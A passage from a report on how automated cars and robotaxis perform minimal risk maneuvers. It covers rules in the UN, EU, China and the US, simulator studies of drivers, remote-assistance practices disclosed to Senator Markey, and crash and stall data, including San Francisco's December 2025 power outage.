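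If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must perform a minimal risk maneuver that aims to stop it at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It must be able to change lanes during the maneuver, and it may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. It must also switch on its hazard lights and let the driver intervene. The driver can use the system again only after restarting the powertrain. A Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

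The lane-change requirement partly solves the problem Smith found in SAE International's definition. A Level 3 developer in China cannot build a system that only brakes in its lane and then argue that this is the best the system can do. But the standard is more lenient than Smith's proposal when the ADS is badly damaged. In China, the in-lane stop in his deer example could comply because the damage makes moving to the roadside unsafe. This exception means that a car with impaired sensing does not have to cross two lanes of traffic, but its scope depends heavily on which failures count as severe.

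The table applies three of these laws to the car with the failed radar in the middle lane. It assumes a driver on board for the two Level 3 rules and none for the EU rule.

| Law | Does the failed radar start an MRM? | May the car stop in the middle lane? | When may it drive itself again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, Level 3 | Only if the driver does not take over | Possibly, since its own lane is on the list of stopping places | After an engine restart |
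| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Only if the ADS can no longer do the whole driving task | Only if that is the "safest possible place" | After checks confirm that the cause is gone |
| China's GB 44721, Level 3 | If the driver fails to take over | Only if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe | After a powertrain restart |

### The United States

No federal safety standard in the United States specifies how an ADS should reach an MRC when it cannot continue driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards that do exist. For automated driving, Kröger and Brettin describe voluntary self-assessment, in which manufacturers publish safety reports based on official guidance.

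The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a suspected defect and require a recall, but usually only after something has gone wrong. In September 2025 it announced plans to change three sets of standards written for cars with human drivers, covering gear selection, windshield wiping and defrosting, and lighting. The changes would make it easier to sell a car without manual controls but would not set requirements for its fallback.

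Global Technical Regulation 26 could eventually fill the gap. A country that votes for a global technical regulation has to consider it under its own rulemaking procedure but does not have to adopt it.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Vehicle Code requires that the car be able to come to a complete stop if the technology fails and the operator does not or cannot take over. A stop in the middle lane of a freeway would satisfy that wording. From July 2026, a later California law, Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, allows police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and allows emergency officials to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area.

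Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires a company to get state authorization before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a driver. The company must certify that its vehicle can reach an MRC if the ADS can no longer do the driving, but the certification does not depend on where the vehicle stops. The company must also give emergency services a plan that explains how to contact the company and how to remove a stopped vehicle from the road.

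### After the stop

Kröger and Brettin searched EU, German, Swiss and US federal regulation and the main technical standards, and found no detailed requirements for getting a car from its minimal risk condition back into traffic or to a repair shop.

The gap is smallest when the cause of the stop has disappeared, because the EU rule on confirmation then applies and German law provides for a supervisor's help, but the rules still give little guidance on how to merge from a standstill. If the cause remains and somebody has to remove the car, Kröger and Brettin find no information at all. This slightly overstates the gap in the EU, where the 6 km/h exception applies, though the exception only lets a car move to a better place nearby.

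The law is least clear about partial failures. If a car stops because it has lost one of its two power supplies, leaving it on the shoulder exposes it to passing traffic, while driving it to the next exit risks a second failure at speed. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Regulations can specify a remote supervisor's training and driving license in great detail but describe the work only vaguely.

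Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants to see what a supervisor might face, and drew up decision trees for five causes of an MRM, including a failed power supply. In most cases the car could start its MRM safely and reach an MRC. Many sequences then ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, which is the situation the rules cover least. The exercise shows that such situations are plausible, but not how common they are, because no probabilities were assigned.

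A supervisor may even find both options unacceptable, because the car is in a dangerous place and moving it is also dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting the ODD to places where an MRM can end with an acceptable risk. A robotaxi might then have to avoid a long bridge without a shoulder, even if it could drive across without difficulty. This would prevent the dilemma but could close many useful roads to automated cars. They also consider letting a damaged car drive a little farther to a better stopping place, but only if it can still do so safely.

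### How much regulators can learn about compliance

A type approval means that an authority accepted the manufacturer's tests and documents, but it does not show how often the approved cars stop on real roads, where they stop, or how long they stay there. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argued that whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable depends on those three things.

The EU regulation provides some of the necessary evidence by requiring the ADS to record each time it starts an MRM or reaches an MRC, along with the reason, time and GPS position. These records can show how often a car stops. They are less useful for judging the stopping place, because ordinary GPS can be off by more than the width of a lane, so a car on the shoulder may look the same as one in traffic. The required events also don't include leaving an MRC, so an investigator would have to work out the length of a stop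 from other entries, such as a restart of the ADS. Access to the data depends on EU and national law.

Stops that should have happened but didn't are harder to find. If a car fails to detect that it has left its ODD and keeps driving, it does not start an MRM, so none is recorded.

Reporting rules can also leave out dangerous stops. SAE International noted that the UN draft's reporting rules omit unsafe stopping places and conflicts with other road users during an MRC. If our car stopped in the middle lane and several drivers had to swerve around it, the duty to report a failure to reach an MRC would not cover the stop.

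## Human studies: occupants, other drivers and remote operators

A minimal risk maneuver (MRM) depends on people as well as the car. Someone in the driver's seat may take over, drivers behind have to avoid the car, and a remote operator may have to get it moving again. Designers and regulators must make assumptions about how these people will behave. Researchers have tested some of those assumptions in simulators, with occupants and other drivers. The evidence on remote operators is weaker and comes mostly from expert discussion and what companies choose to disclose.

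### Occupants who would rather overtake

Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, asked under what conditions an MRM makes a collision less likely when a driver is on board. He began by showing 49 people videos of an automated car on a three-lane highway. In each of five situations, the car stopped in its lane or changed lanes to the left or right. The participants generally preferred a lane change to a stop, and the left lane to the right. But when they had to choose where the car should finally stop, they chose the shoulder.

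He then put 56 people in a moving driving simulator. Twice, while driving in the right lane, their car came to an obstacle, announced an MRM and began to stop, once in the lane and once on the shoulder. The simulated automation made no mistakes, so the occupants, unlike the car, could safely do nothing. About 64% still intervened at least once, and almost all of them steered left to overtake the obstacle. Several didn't notice traffic approaching from behind, and there were four crashes.

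For one group, Karakaya disconnected the accelerator and brake pedals to see whether blocking the driver would reduce the risk. The steering wheel still worked, but it strongly resisted any attempt to leave the planned path. Some participants forced it and moved into the middle lane, where they could neither speed up nor brake. This group had more crashes and other dangerous events than the group with working pedals, and its members were no less likely to intervene.

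Karakaya concludes that a manufacturer who wants to prevent the driver from intervening has to disconnect the steering as well as both pedals, which requires steering without a mechanical link. The driver then could not correct a faulty MRM either. His experiments don't show how often that would matter, because he did not test faulty maneuvers.

### What a better display changed

If manufacturers cannot block the driver, or are not legally allowed to, they can try to help the driver choose well. Karakaya tested this with 36 people and a head-up display that projected information onto the road ahead. The basic version marked the obstacle and showed the path the car was about to take. The other also recommended what to do, taking into account whether the middle lane was free.

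About 73% of the participants took over at least once, and the recommendations did not change that share. When other cars occupied the middle lane, 70% of the drivers who took over with the basic display still went left, either braking until a gap opened or misjudging the gap and crashing. With the recommendations, only 21% went left, and more drivers stopped on the shoulder or used it to pass on the right. Collisions occurred with both displays, but less often with the recommendations.

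The two simulator experiments also differed in timing. In the pedal experiment, the car began its MRM about three seconds after announcing it, and drivers first intervened after six seconds on average, when the car was already maneuvering. In the display experiment, the car announced the MRM 6.5 seconds in advance, and drivers intervened after about four seconds, usually before the maneuver began. An earlier announcement may therefore prevent the driver and the car from steering against each other, but the experiments used different simulators and displays, so the extra time may not explain why drivers intervened before the maneuver.

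Knowing that the car has a fallback might also make drivers less ready to take over. Karakaya cites an experiment by Ichinose and colleagues in which all drivers had to take over before a construction site. Three of the 14 who had been told about an MRM function crashed, compared with one of the 14 who had not. This is weak evidence, because chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time if the information made no difference.

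Karakaya's own samples are small too. With 56 participants, the 64% intervention rate is compatible with a true rate of about 51% to 76%. A more basic problem is that a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so people may take risks they would avoid on a road. Or they may be more obedient because an experimenter is watching. Karakaya warns against extrapolating his frequencies to real traffic.

The participants could also see the obstacle and a way around it. In a car that stops because its radar has failed, the driver may see only open road. That might strengthen the urge to keep driving, but these experiments did not test it. The results also do not apply directly to a robotaxi passenger in the back seat, who cannot take the wheel.

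### Drivers behind the stopping car

Under the formal models in the theory section, the following driver is responsible for avoiding a stopped car. Karakaya tested how well drivers do this in a simulator study with 35 people, who each encountered an automated car in six situations. The car faced an obstacle and either stopped in its lane, stopped on the shoulder or swerved left. The swerve represented an occupant taking over, as most had done in the earlier experiments. The participant drove either directly behind the car or one lane to its left.

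People differ in how hard they normally brake and steer, so each participant first drove through an easy situation and a critical one. Karakaya used these two drives as a personal scale for the participant's later reactions. If a driver reacted to an MRM much as they had to the critical situation, they had found the MRM hard to control.

From both lanes, the shoulder stop was the easiest to handle, followed by the swerve and then the in-lane stop. So an occupant who intervened by swerving was less of a problem for the driver behind than the MRM that a car performs when it cannot leave its lane. Karakaya still does not recommend swerving as an MRM because, as his occupant experiments show, a driver who swerves may hit somebody in the next lane.

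The ranking supports BSI's order of stopping places, which puts the shoulder above a traffic lane. Karakaya measured how well drivers coped, not how often they crash on real roads, so the ranking doesn't show how much more dangerous the in-lane stop is. His participants were also near the automated car when it began its maneuver. A driver who arrives a minute later has a harder task, because the car is already stationary.

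Rejoining traffic after the stop is also difficult for drivers. In the occupant experiments, most participants who had come to a standstill pulled out to the left and drove slowly along the middle lane instead of using the shoulder to pass the obstacle and gather speed. Karakaya recommends that the car help drivers rejoin traffic. In a car without a driver, a remote operator might have to handle the maneuver.

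### One request for help

In February and March 2026, seven companies sent letters to US Senator Edward Markey describing their remote assistance, in which the automated driving system (ADS) keeps control of the car. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for the self-driving truck company Aurora, compares the work to that of a dispatcher who advises human truck drivers.

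Motional's letter gives the example of a robotaxi that finds unusual traffic controls at a pickup area. The request goes through these steps:

1. The car stops and sends the remote center a description of the situation and a proposed plan.
2. An agent looks at the scene through the car's exterior cameras and sensors. The agent approves the plan or suggests another one, for example two lane changes to get around a blocked stretch.
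3. Just before moving, the ADS checks the surroundings again. If there is something in the path, the car waits, whatever the agent suggested.
4. If the path is clear, the car drives on. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car remains in a minimal risk condition (MRC), and Motional may send someone to it.

At Waymo, software assigns each request to an available agent with the right certification. The agent has not been watching the car beforehand and returns to a common pool afterwards. According to Waymo's letter, agents answer within seconds on average, and the ADS resolves most requests before they reply. In one case Waymo describes, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed merging again, and the car drove on.

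Remote driving gives the human much more control. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to say it allows this, as a last resort for moving a stuck car. According to Tesla's letter, operators can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool for a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, the car takes about 34 seconds to travel 30 m. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The tool is close to the boundary between assistance and driving, because the agent chooses when the car moves and in what direction.

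### Staying, rejoining or limping away

Answering a question about a blocked pickup area is easier than deciding what to do with a car that has stopped because of a fault. The operator has to find out what failed, whether the fault has cleared, what the traffic is doing and perhaps how the passengers are. Kröger and Brettin tried to map these decisions in their two brainstorming sessions, using what they call scenario trees.

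A scenario tree starts with one cause, such as a failed power supply or a lost data connection. The group then asks a series of yes-or-no questions. For the power supply, it might ask whether a backup has taken over, whether the car can reach the shoulder, and whether the radio still works. Each answer opens a new branch, and each branch ends in a final state, such as a return to traffic or a wait for recovery.

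Ten independent yes-or-no questions in such a tree would produce 1,024 sequences, so the group had to make many assumptions to keep the tree manageable. Kröger and Brettin regard the number of assumptions as a sign of how complicated the operator's task is, and say that the assumptions need checking.

In a few branches, the car would have kept driving when doing so broke traffic rules or when conditions were outside its design. A designer might overlook these problems, and they raise the question of whether someone should monitor such cars continuously. Other branches suggested cheap improvements, such as smarter door locks. The group had at most eight participants and considered only five causes, so it may have missed other problems. Nobody tested whether real operators would choose well.

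Once the car has stopped, the operator can leave it there, return it to traffic, or let it limp (drive a short way with reduced capability) to a better place. The law may rule out some of these options until the cause of the stop is gone. The table gives Kröger and Brettin's reasoning for highways and for city or rural roads.

| Where the car stopped | After a fault | At the edge of its ODD or after an unexpected event |
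|---|---|---|
| Highway lane | Check whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check at once whether it can continue the trip |
| Highway shoulder | Compare the risk of staying with that of rejoining traffic or limping to the exit | If the cause has gone, decide whether rejoining is safe; if not, stay or limp to the exit |
| City lane | Move it aside unless the fault makes moving riskier than staying | Move it aside slowly if the conditions allow |
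| City shoulder | Leave it there and arrange recovery | Leave it there, or rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

The choice is harder on a highway because both staying and moving can be dangerous. If the car with the failed radar has stopped in the middle lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it. But the fault could make the car swerve into another lane, or the connection could drop partway through the move. Other drivers who have got used to the stopped car may also be surprised when it starts to move.

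The operator may reasonably leave a fully working car on the highway shoulder. For example, if the car stopped for heavy rain that has since ended, the ADS can drive again, but merging from a standstill into traffic at 105 km/h may be riskier than waiting. In a city, speeds are lower and drivers expect to see stopped vehicles, so the operator usually has more time and takes less risk by leaving the car at the roadside.

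Kröger and Brettin rank these options by risk in a figure. The ranking is illustrative, not measured, and they say real data could change the order. An operator could not use it to decide whether a particular car should move. They considered only privately owned cars, which leaves out problems specific to fleets, such as several cars needing the same shoulder.

They base their doubts about the operator on argument rather than experiments. They expect errors because operators alternate between long quiet periods and sudden, difficult decisions, possibly about several cars at once and during shift work. They think errors will become rarer with experience, but find it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error depends on a human when it gets stuck.

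### What seven companies disclosed

Markey asked the companies about matters that bear on these doubts, including staffing, training, shifts and delay. The table draws on their letters and on later answers reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Delay is the time information takes to travel one way between the car and the remote center, in milliseconds (ms).

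| Company | Where remote staff work | Training | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Courses, shadowing, supervised practice and skill tests | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Multi-day course and simulations, then supervised work with real cars | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | About 60 days | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
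| Nuro | United States | Structured program, length not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Classroom, driving and simulated cases | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Certification for each type of request, renewed every six months | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Several centers in the United States | Program that follows California's rules | At worst 333 ms |

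Staff at Aurora work 12-hour shifts. Those at May Mobility do less than seven hours of active work and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, and those at Tesla typically spend 7.5 hours at their stations. All three companies have procedures for staff who report fatigue, but none published error rates that would show whether longer shifts lead to worse decisions.

Markey criticized Waymo for being the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold local driver's licenses rather than US ones. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States. Remote staff at the other companies generally hold US licenses, though Motional made an exception for a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one.

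None of the seven companies said how often its cars need help. Waymo and May Mobility called this confidential business information, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That shows a change in the kind of help its cars need, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

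According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides over 400,000 rides a week. If all 70 worked without a pause, they could spend at most an average of 1.8 minutes on each ride. This makes it implausible that they continuously steer the cars, as some critics of robotaxis suspect. But the average is weak evidence of how much the cars depend on people at difficult moments, and it doesn't show what happens when many cars request help at once.

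### Whether the car can reject bad advice

The companies' main defense is that remote staff only advise and the ADS remains responsible for safety. If an agent's suggestion is late or wrong, the ADS should detect the danger and reject the suggestion. In most of the letters, the companies also say that a car that loses its connection can reach a safe stop without help. Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its program in 2025, and reports that the auditors confirmed that it follows industry guidelines for remote assistance.

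This argument makes Markey's findings on delay less worrying. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An agent takes seconds to understand a scene and answer, so the extra 100 ms from the Philippines adds little. Changes in the scene during those seconds matter more. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 25 m in five seconds, and the car has to notice this whether the agent is in Arizona or Manila.

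The ADS can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect something in the way. It is much less able to check an answer about what a scene means, since it may have asked for help because it could not interpret the scene. Markey's office cites a preliminary finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US license contributed, but offers no evidence for either.

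One incident does not show how often such errors happen, and the companies have not released the data needed to work that out. Motional wrote that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars. The other six companies gave no comparable account of their incidents, although some pointed to the crash reports they file with the federal regulator.

Markey (2026) asked the regulator, NHTSA, to investigate. He conceded in his letter that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he was preparing a bill with rules on where operators work, their qualifications, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report. Reporting rules could show how often operators give wrong answers and how often the ADS catches them.

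## Crash and operating data: how dangerous stopped vehicles are

Crash records are needed to show how often drivers hit stopped cars on real roads, because simulator studies like Karakaya's cannot. Most of these records concern ordinary cars that have broken down.

### Disabled cars

Between 2016 and 2018, crashes involving disabled vehicles killed an estimated 566 people and injured 14,371 a year in the United States, according to *Stopped Vehicle Crashes Kill Hundreds Annually*. The estimates come from *Frequency and cost of crashes, fatalities, and injuries involving disabled vehicles* (Spicer, Bahouth and colleagues, 2021), which used two federal databases and counted only crashes in which poor visibility of the disabled vehicle was likely a factor. The total for all disabled vehicles is therefore probably higher. However, a maker of hazard lights commissioned the study and had an interest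 in a high estimate.

In 95% of these crashes, a moving vehicle hit a stationary one. But more than half of the deaths occurred when a vehicle hit someone on foot, such as a person leaving the disabled car. The danger of a stop therefore depends heavily on whether people get out. Robotaxis have an advantage here because they have no driver who might get out to check the engine, and Waymo tells passengers to stay seated and belted, though they may leave if they think it best. That advantage shrinks once a recovery crew arrives.

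AAA's *Highway Heroes at Risk* reports that passing vehicles killed 123 roadside assistance workers between 2015 and 2021. National crash data showed only about 34 because police reports had listed many of the victims as pedestrians. Colorado Department of Transportation's *Roadside assistance providers fatally struck by vehicles at the roadside* reports that about 89% of the deaths were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph (89 km/h) or more, almost all of them interstates or similar highways. It also reports that 63% happened in darkness and 84% happened without rain, snow or a slippery road.

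In 63% of cases, the vehicle had left the road before it hit the worker or one of the parked vehicles. A car that reaches the shoulder can therefore still be hit, which fits BSI's decision to rank parking areas and lay-bys above the shoulder. The figure doesn't show that the shoulder is as dangerous as a lane, because crews may do most of their work on the shoulder.

Ordinary motorists who die beside their cars may be just as hard to find in the records. The AAA Foundation's *Roadside Fatalities* (April 2026) described a project to identify such deaths by combining crash databases with other sources.

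### Why a count is not a risk per minute

An engineer cannot calculate the risk of a ten-minute stop from the 566 deaths alone, because the calculation also requires the number of stops and their length. If American drivers made 50 million stops a year, each lasting 30 minutes, there would be one death for every 2.7 million minutes stopped. If they made only 10 million stops of ten minutes each, there would be one death for every 180,000 minutes, and each minute stopped would be 15 times as dangerous.

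Comparing the lane with the shoulder raises the same difficulty. The national totals cover all types of road and combine both kinds of stop. Even if we knew that half of the deaths involved cars stopped in a lane, we would also need to know what share of stopped time cars spend there. If it is 5%, a minute stopped in a lane is 19 times as dangerous as a minute stopped elsewhere. If it is 20%, it is four times as dangerous. The break-even example in the theory section assumed a ratio of ten, which we can't confirm or refute from these crash counts.

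The danger also depends on traffic. At three in the morning, few drivers have to avoid the stopped car, but they may be tired or drunk and will see it late. The share of deaths that happen in darkness suggests that night stops are more dangerous per minute, but proving this would require counting the stops that happen at night.

### When other drivers hit a stopped robotaxi

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports through December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers. After they removed duplicates and events that were not crashes on public roads, 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles remained. In 429 (58%), the automated vehicle was stationary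 just before the impact. In another 184, it was moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, though the speed alone does not show whether it was slowing down or moving off.

Most crashes into stationary vehicles were minor. The researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported 14% of these crashes to the police, compared with 44% of crashes in which the automated vehicle was travelling at 11 mph (18 km/h) or more. About two thirds of all the crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or lower, so these figures provide little evidence about stopping on a freeway.

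The study calculates rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in the period and had 64 crashes that someone might have reported to the police. The Waymo car was stationary in 28 of them, or about 0.56 per million miles. The study gives no such rate for human drivers, but it does compare Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes between two vehicles with the human rate. The human rates exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate driverless cars.

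| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Vehicle behind hits it | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. Other drivers also seem to have run into Waymo's cars less often than into each other, but with only 13 such crashes, the confidence interval includes 1 and the difference could be chance. According to ScienceBlog, an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million Waymo miles found a slight increase in Phoenix in crashes where another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car.

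*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of vehicles with human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the federal reports from all operators and compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The results do not show the unusually large share of stationary vehicles that one might expect if robotaxis stopped where drivers did not anticipate it.

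In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65% of the automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. Other drivers may be scraping stopped robotaxis as they squeeze past. Part of the gap could also arise because automated cars seldom sideswipe anyone while moving, so stationary cases make up a larger share of a smaller total. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 0.18 sideswipes per million miles, compared with 0.77 for human drivers. If Jang's shares applied to those rates, other drivers would sideswipe a stationary Waymo about 0.12 times per million miles and a stationary human-driven car about 0.05 times. But the first figure would rest on about six crashes, and the two studies selected their crashes differently. Robotaxis also stop often for passengers, which may explain the difference even if none of them stalled.

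### Telling a stall from a red light

In these figures, "stopped" covers both a car waiting at a red light and a car that stopped in the middle of an intersection because it couldn't continue. Separating them requires reading the description of each crash, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* did for the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and in 24 of those the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a traffic light. At least half of the rear impacts therefore happened at stops that a human driver would also have made.

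The other 24 were not all stalls, since a car may also slow for a turn or wait for a pedestrian. In the IIHS data, at most 28 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved a stalled car, and probably far fewer did.

Tow counts can also overstate the damage to robotaxis. In Jang's larger set of reports, which runs to August 2026, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Jang's explanation is that operators fetch any car that cannot resume driving by itself, however small the damage, so a tow is poor evidence of a severe crash.

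### How often robotaxis stall

Crash reports include a stall only when it leads to a crash. In San Francisco, officials documented dozens of unexpected stops that impeded traffic in the months before August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. At that time, California did not require operators to report stops in detail. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* now requires them to report each "stoppage event", a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

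The best public count of stops comes from the power outage of December 20, 2025. Waymo at first declined to give regulators a number, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. In a filing three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed 1,593 stoppage events between noon and 11 p.m. among the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's count, which is much smaller because it depends on people reporting incidents. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times.

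Counts from ordinary weeks are harder to find. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an independent index of the state filings, lists row counts for the files that Zoox, another robotaxi company, submitted for the second quarter of 2026.

| Count | When and where | Fleet or exposure | Reporting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,593 stops of at least two minutes | Dec. 20, 2025, noon to 11 p.m., outage area | 829 cars, each for part of the time | Waymo's own records |
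| 42 incidents | Dec. 20, 2025, 2 p.m. to midnight, San Francisco | Not given | SFMTA, from calls to 311 and 911, fire officials and transit operators, without duplicates |
| 6 incidents | Dec. 13, 2025, San Francisco | Not given | SFMTA, from city records |
| At least 63 manual retrievals | Dec. 20, 2025, San Francisco | Not given | SFCTA, in an account of a city hearing |
| 935 driverless stoppage entries | April to June 2026, California | 50,433 driverless trip entries | Zoox's state filing, indexed by Platform Aeronaut |

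During the outage, the 829 cars spent at most 11 hours each in the area, so on average they stalled at least once every 5.7 hours of operation. Each stop lasted two minutes or more, which adds up to at least 53 hours. Neither figure is representative of a normal day.

Zoox's files give a rate of about 1.9 stops per 100 driverless trips, if each row is one event. A rate per mile would be better, because trips are a doubtful measure of exposure. For Zoox cars with a safety driver, the index lists 671 stops and only 771 trips, presumably because those cars do much of their driving without passengers.

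Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million requested Waymo trips in California in the last quarter of 2025, but a stoppage rate cannot be calculated because Waymo claims confidentiality for its routine stoppage reports. The company also argues that a stoppage event does not necessarily mean the car blocked the road, because the count can include cars that were yielding or stuck in traffic.

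The city identified three cases on the day of the outage in which Waymo's cars hindered the fire department and seven in which they blocked transit vehicles. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved the cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA believes its figures are too low because staff have more urgent work during an emergency than reporting problems with robotaxis.

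### The operators' case

A developer can reasonably defend a car that stops too often. At city speeds, a needless stop usually delays other people by a few minutes, whereas driving on in a situation the car can't handle may injure someone. If caution makes the whole fleet safer, some blocked lanes may be acceptable.

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles and had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Stalls would cancel out this benefit only if they had caused another 841 injury crashes that the figures leave out, more than four for each of the roughly 182 they include. There is no public evidence of harm on that scale.

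Teoh and colleagues worked independently of Waymo, though they used its mileage, and reached a similar result. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, even though their human benchmark was much lower than Waymo's (1.49 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77). The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles and not on one viral video, which is sound advice for assessing crashes.

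However, a low overall crash rate does not show that stopping keeps it low. Waymo's largest reduction in the number of injury crashes is at intersections, where it had 15 compared with an expected 404. Better attention and obeying the rules could explain much of that. An unexpected stop is most likely to cause a front-to-rear crash, and Waymo had 88 injury crashes of that type, 48% fewer than the expected 169. But these crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and only about a sixth of the human benchmark. A developer could keep the gains at intersections and still choose better places to stop.

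Empty cars also lower the injury figures for automated vehicles. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of reportable crashes had nobody on board. Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of crashes with an occupied automated vehicle and 14% of those with an empty one, compared with 66% of crashes in the human-driven sample. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in injury rates between automated and human-driven vehicles to occupancy. Occupancy doesn't account for Waymo's lower rate of reportable crashes, because those include crashes without injuries.

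Waymo's record does not represent robotaxis in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had a much higher crash rate in San Francisco than human drivers. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about how dangerous it is for the car with the failed radar to stop in the middle lane from 105 km/h.

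### Harm without a crash report

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits another car. The company has a good reason, because police data also omit vehicles that nothing touched, and counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. But the rule excludes one of the main ways a stopped car can hurt people. Understanding AI found such a case on US 101, where two other vehicles collided as one of them passed a stopped Waymo. Near misses, in which a driver swerves and hits nothing, leave no crash to report.

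Delays to emergency services do not appear in crash data either. During the outage, a disabled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFMTA. The agency doesn't report what happened to the patient, so we don't know how much harm the delay did, if any. Blocking a transit vehicle delays more people. One was held up for 41 minutes, and if it was carrying 50 passengers, they lost about 34 hours in total.

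Passengers can also get stuck when a car stops. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported that some people said they were stuck for hours in San Francisco in July 2026. Staying in the car is usually safer than walking into traffic, but a long wait makes people more likely to get out.

Human-driven cars also break down, double-park and block ambulances. None of the stall counts has a comparable figure for these cars, so we cannot tell from them whether robotaxis obstruct roads more often per mile than the cars they replace.

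### Data that would measure the harm

An analyst could replace the invented numbers in the theory section with real data on the number of stops, their length and the crash risk per minute stopped. Freeway lanes, freeway shoulders and city streets would each need a separate calculation, because an average across them would hide the most dangerous stops.

Operators already have much of the data this calculation requires. For every stop, they could publish the start and end times, the cause, whether the car was in a lane, how it got moving again, and whether the stop was a minimal risk condition or a pause for remote assistance. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation, which would supply the denominator. If companies also reported mileage by road type, freeway rates could be calculated separately instead of being averaged into a citywide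 rate.

The crash risk per minute would take longer to establish. If a fleet had no crashes during 15,000 minutes of lane stops, or 1,500 stops of ten minutes each, we could be about 95% confident that the risk was below 0.0002 per minute, the value assumed in the break-even example. A large fleet might collect that many stops on city streets fairly soon, but stops in the middle lane of a freeway should be much rarer. For those, near misses would be more informative. A stopped car whose sensors still work could record how many approaching drivers braked hard or swerved, and how many passed without trouble.

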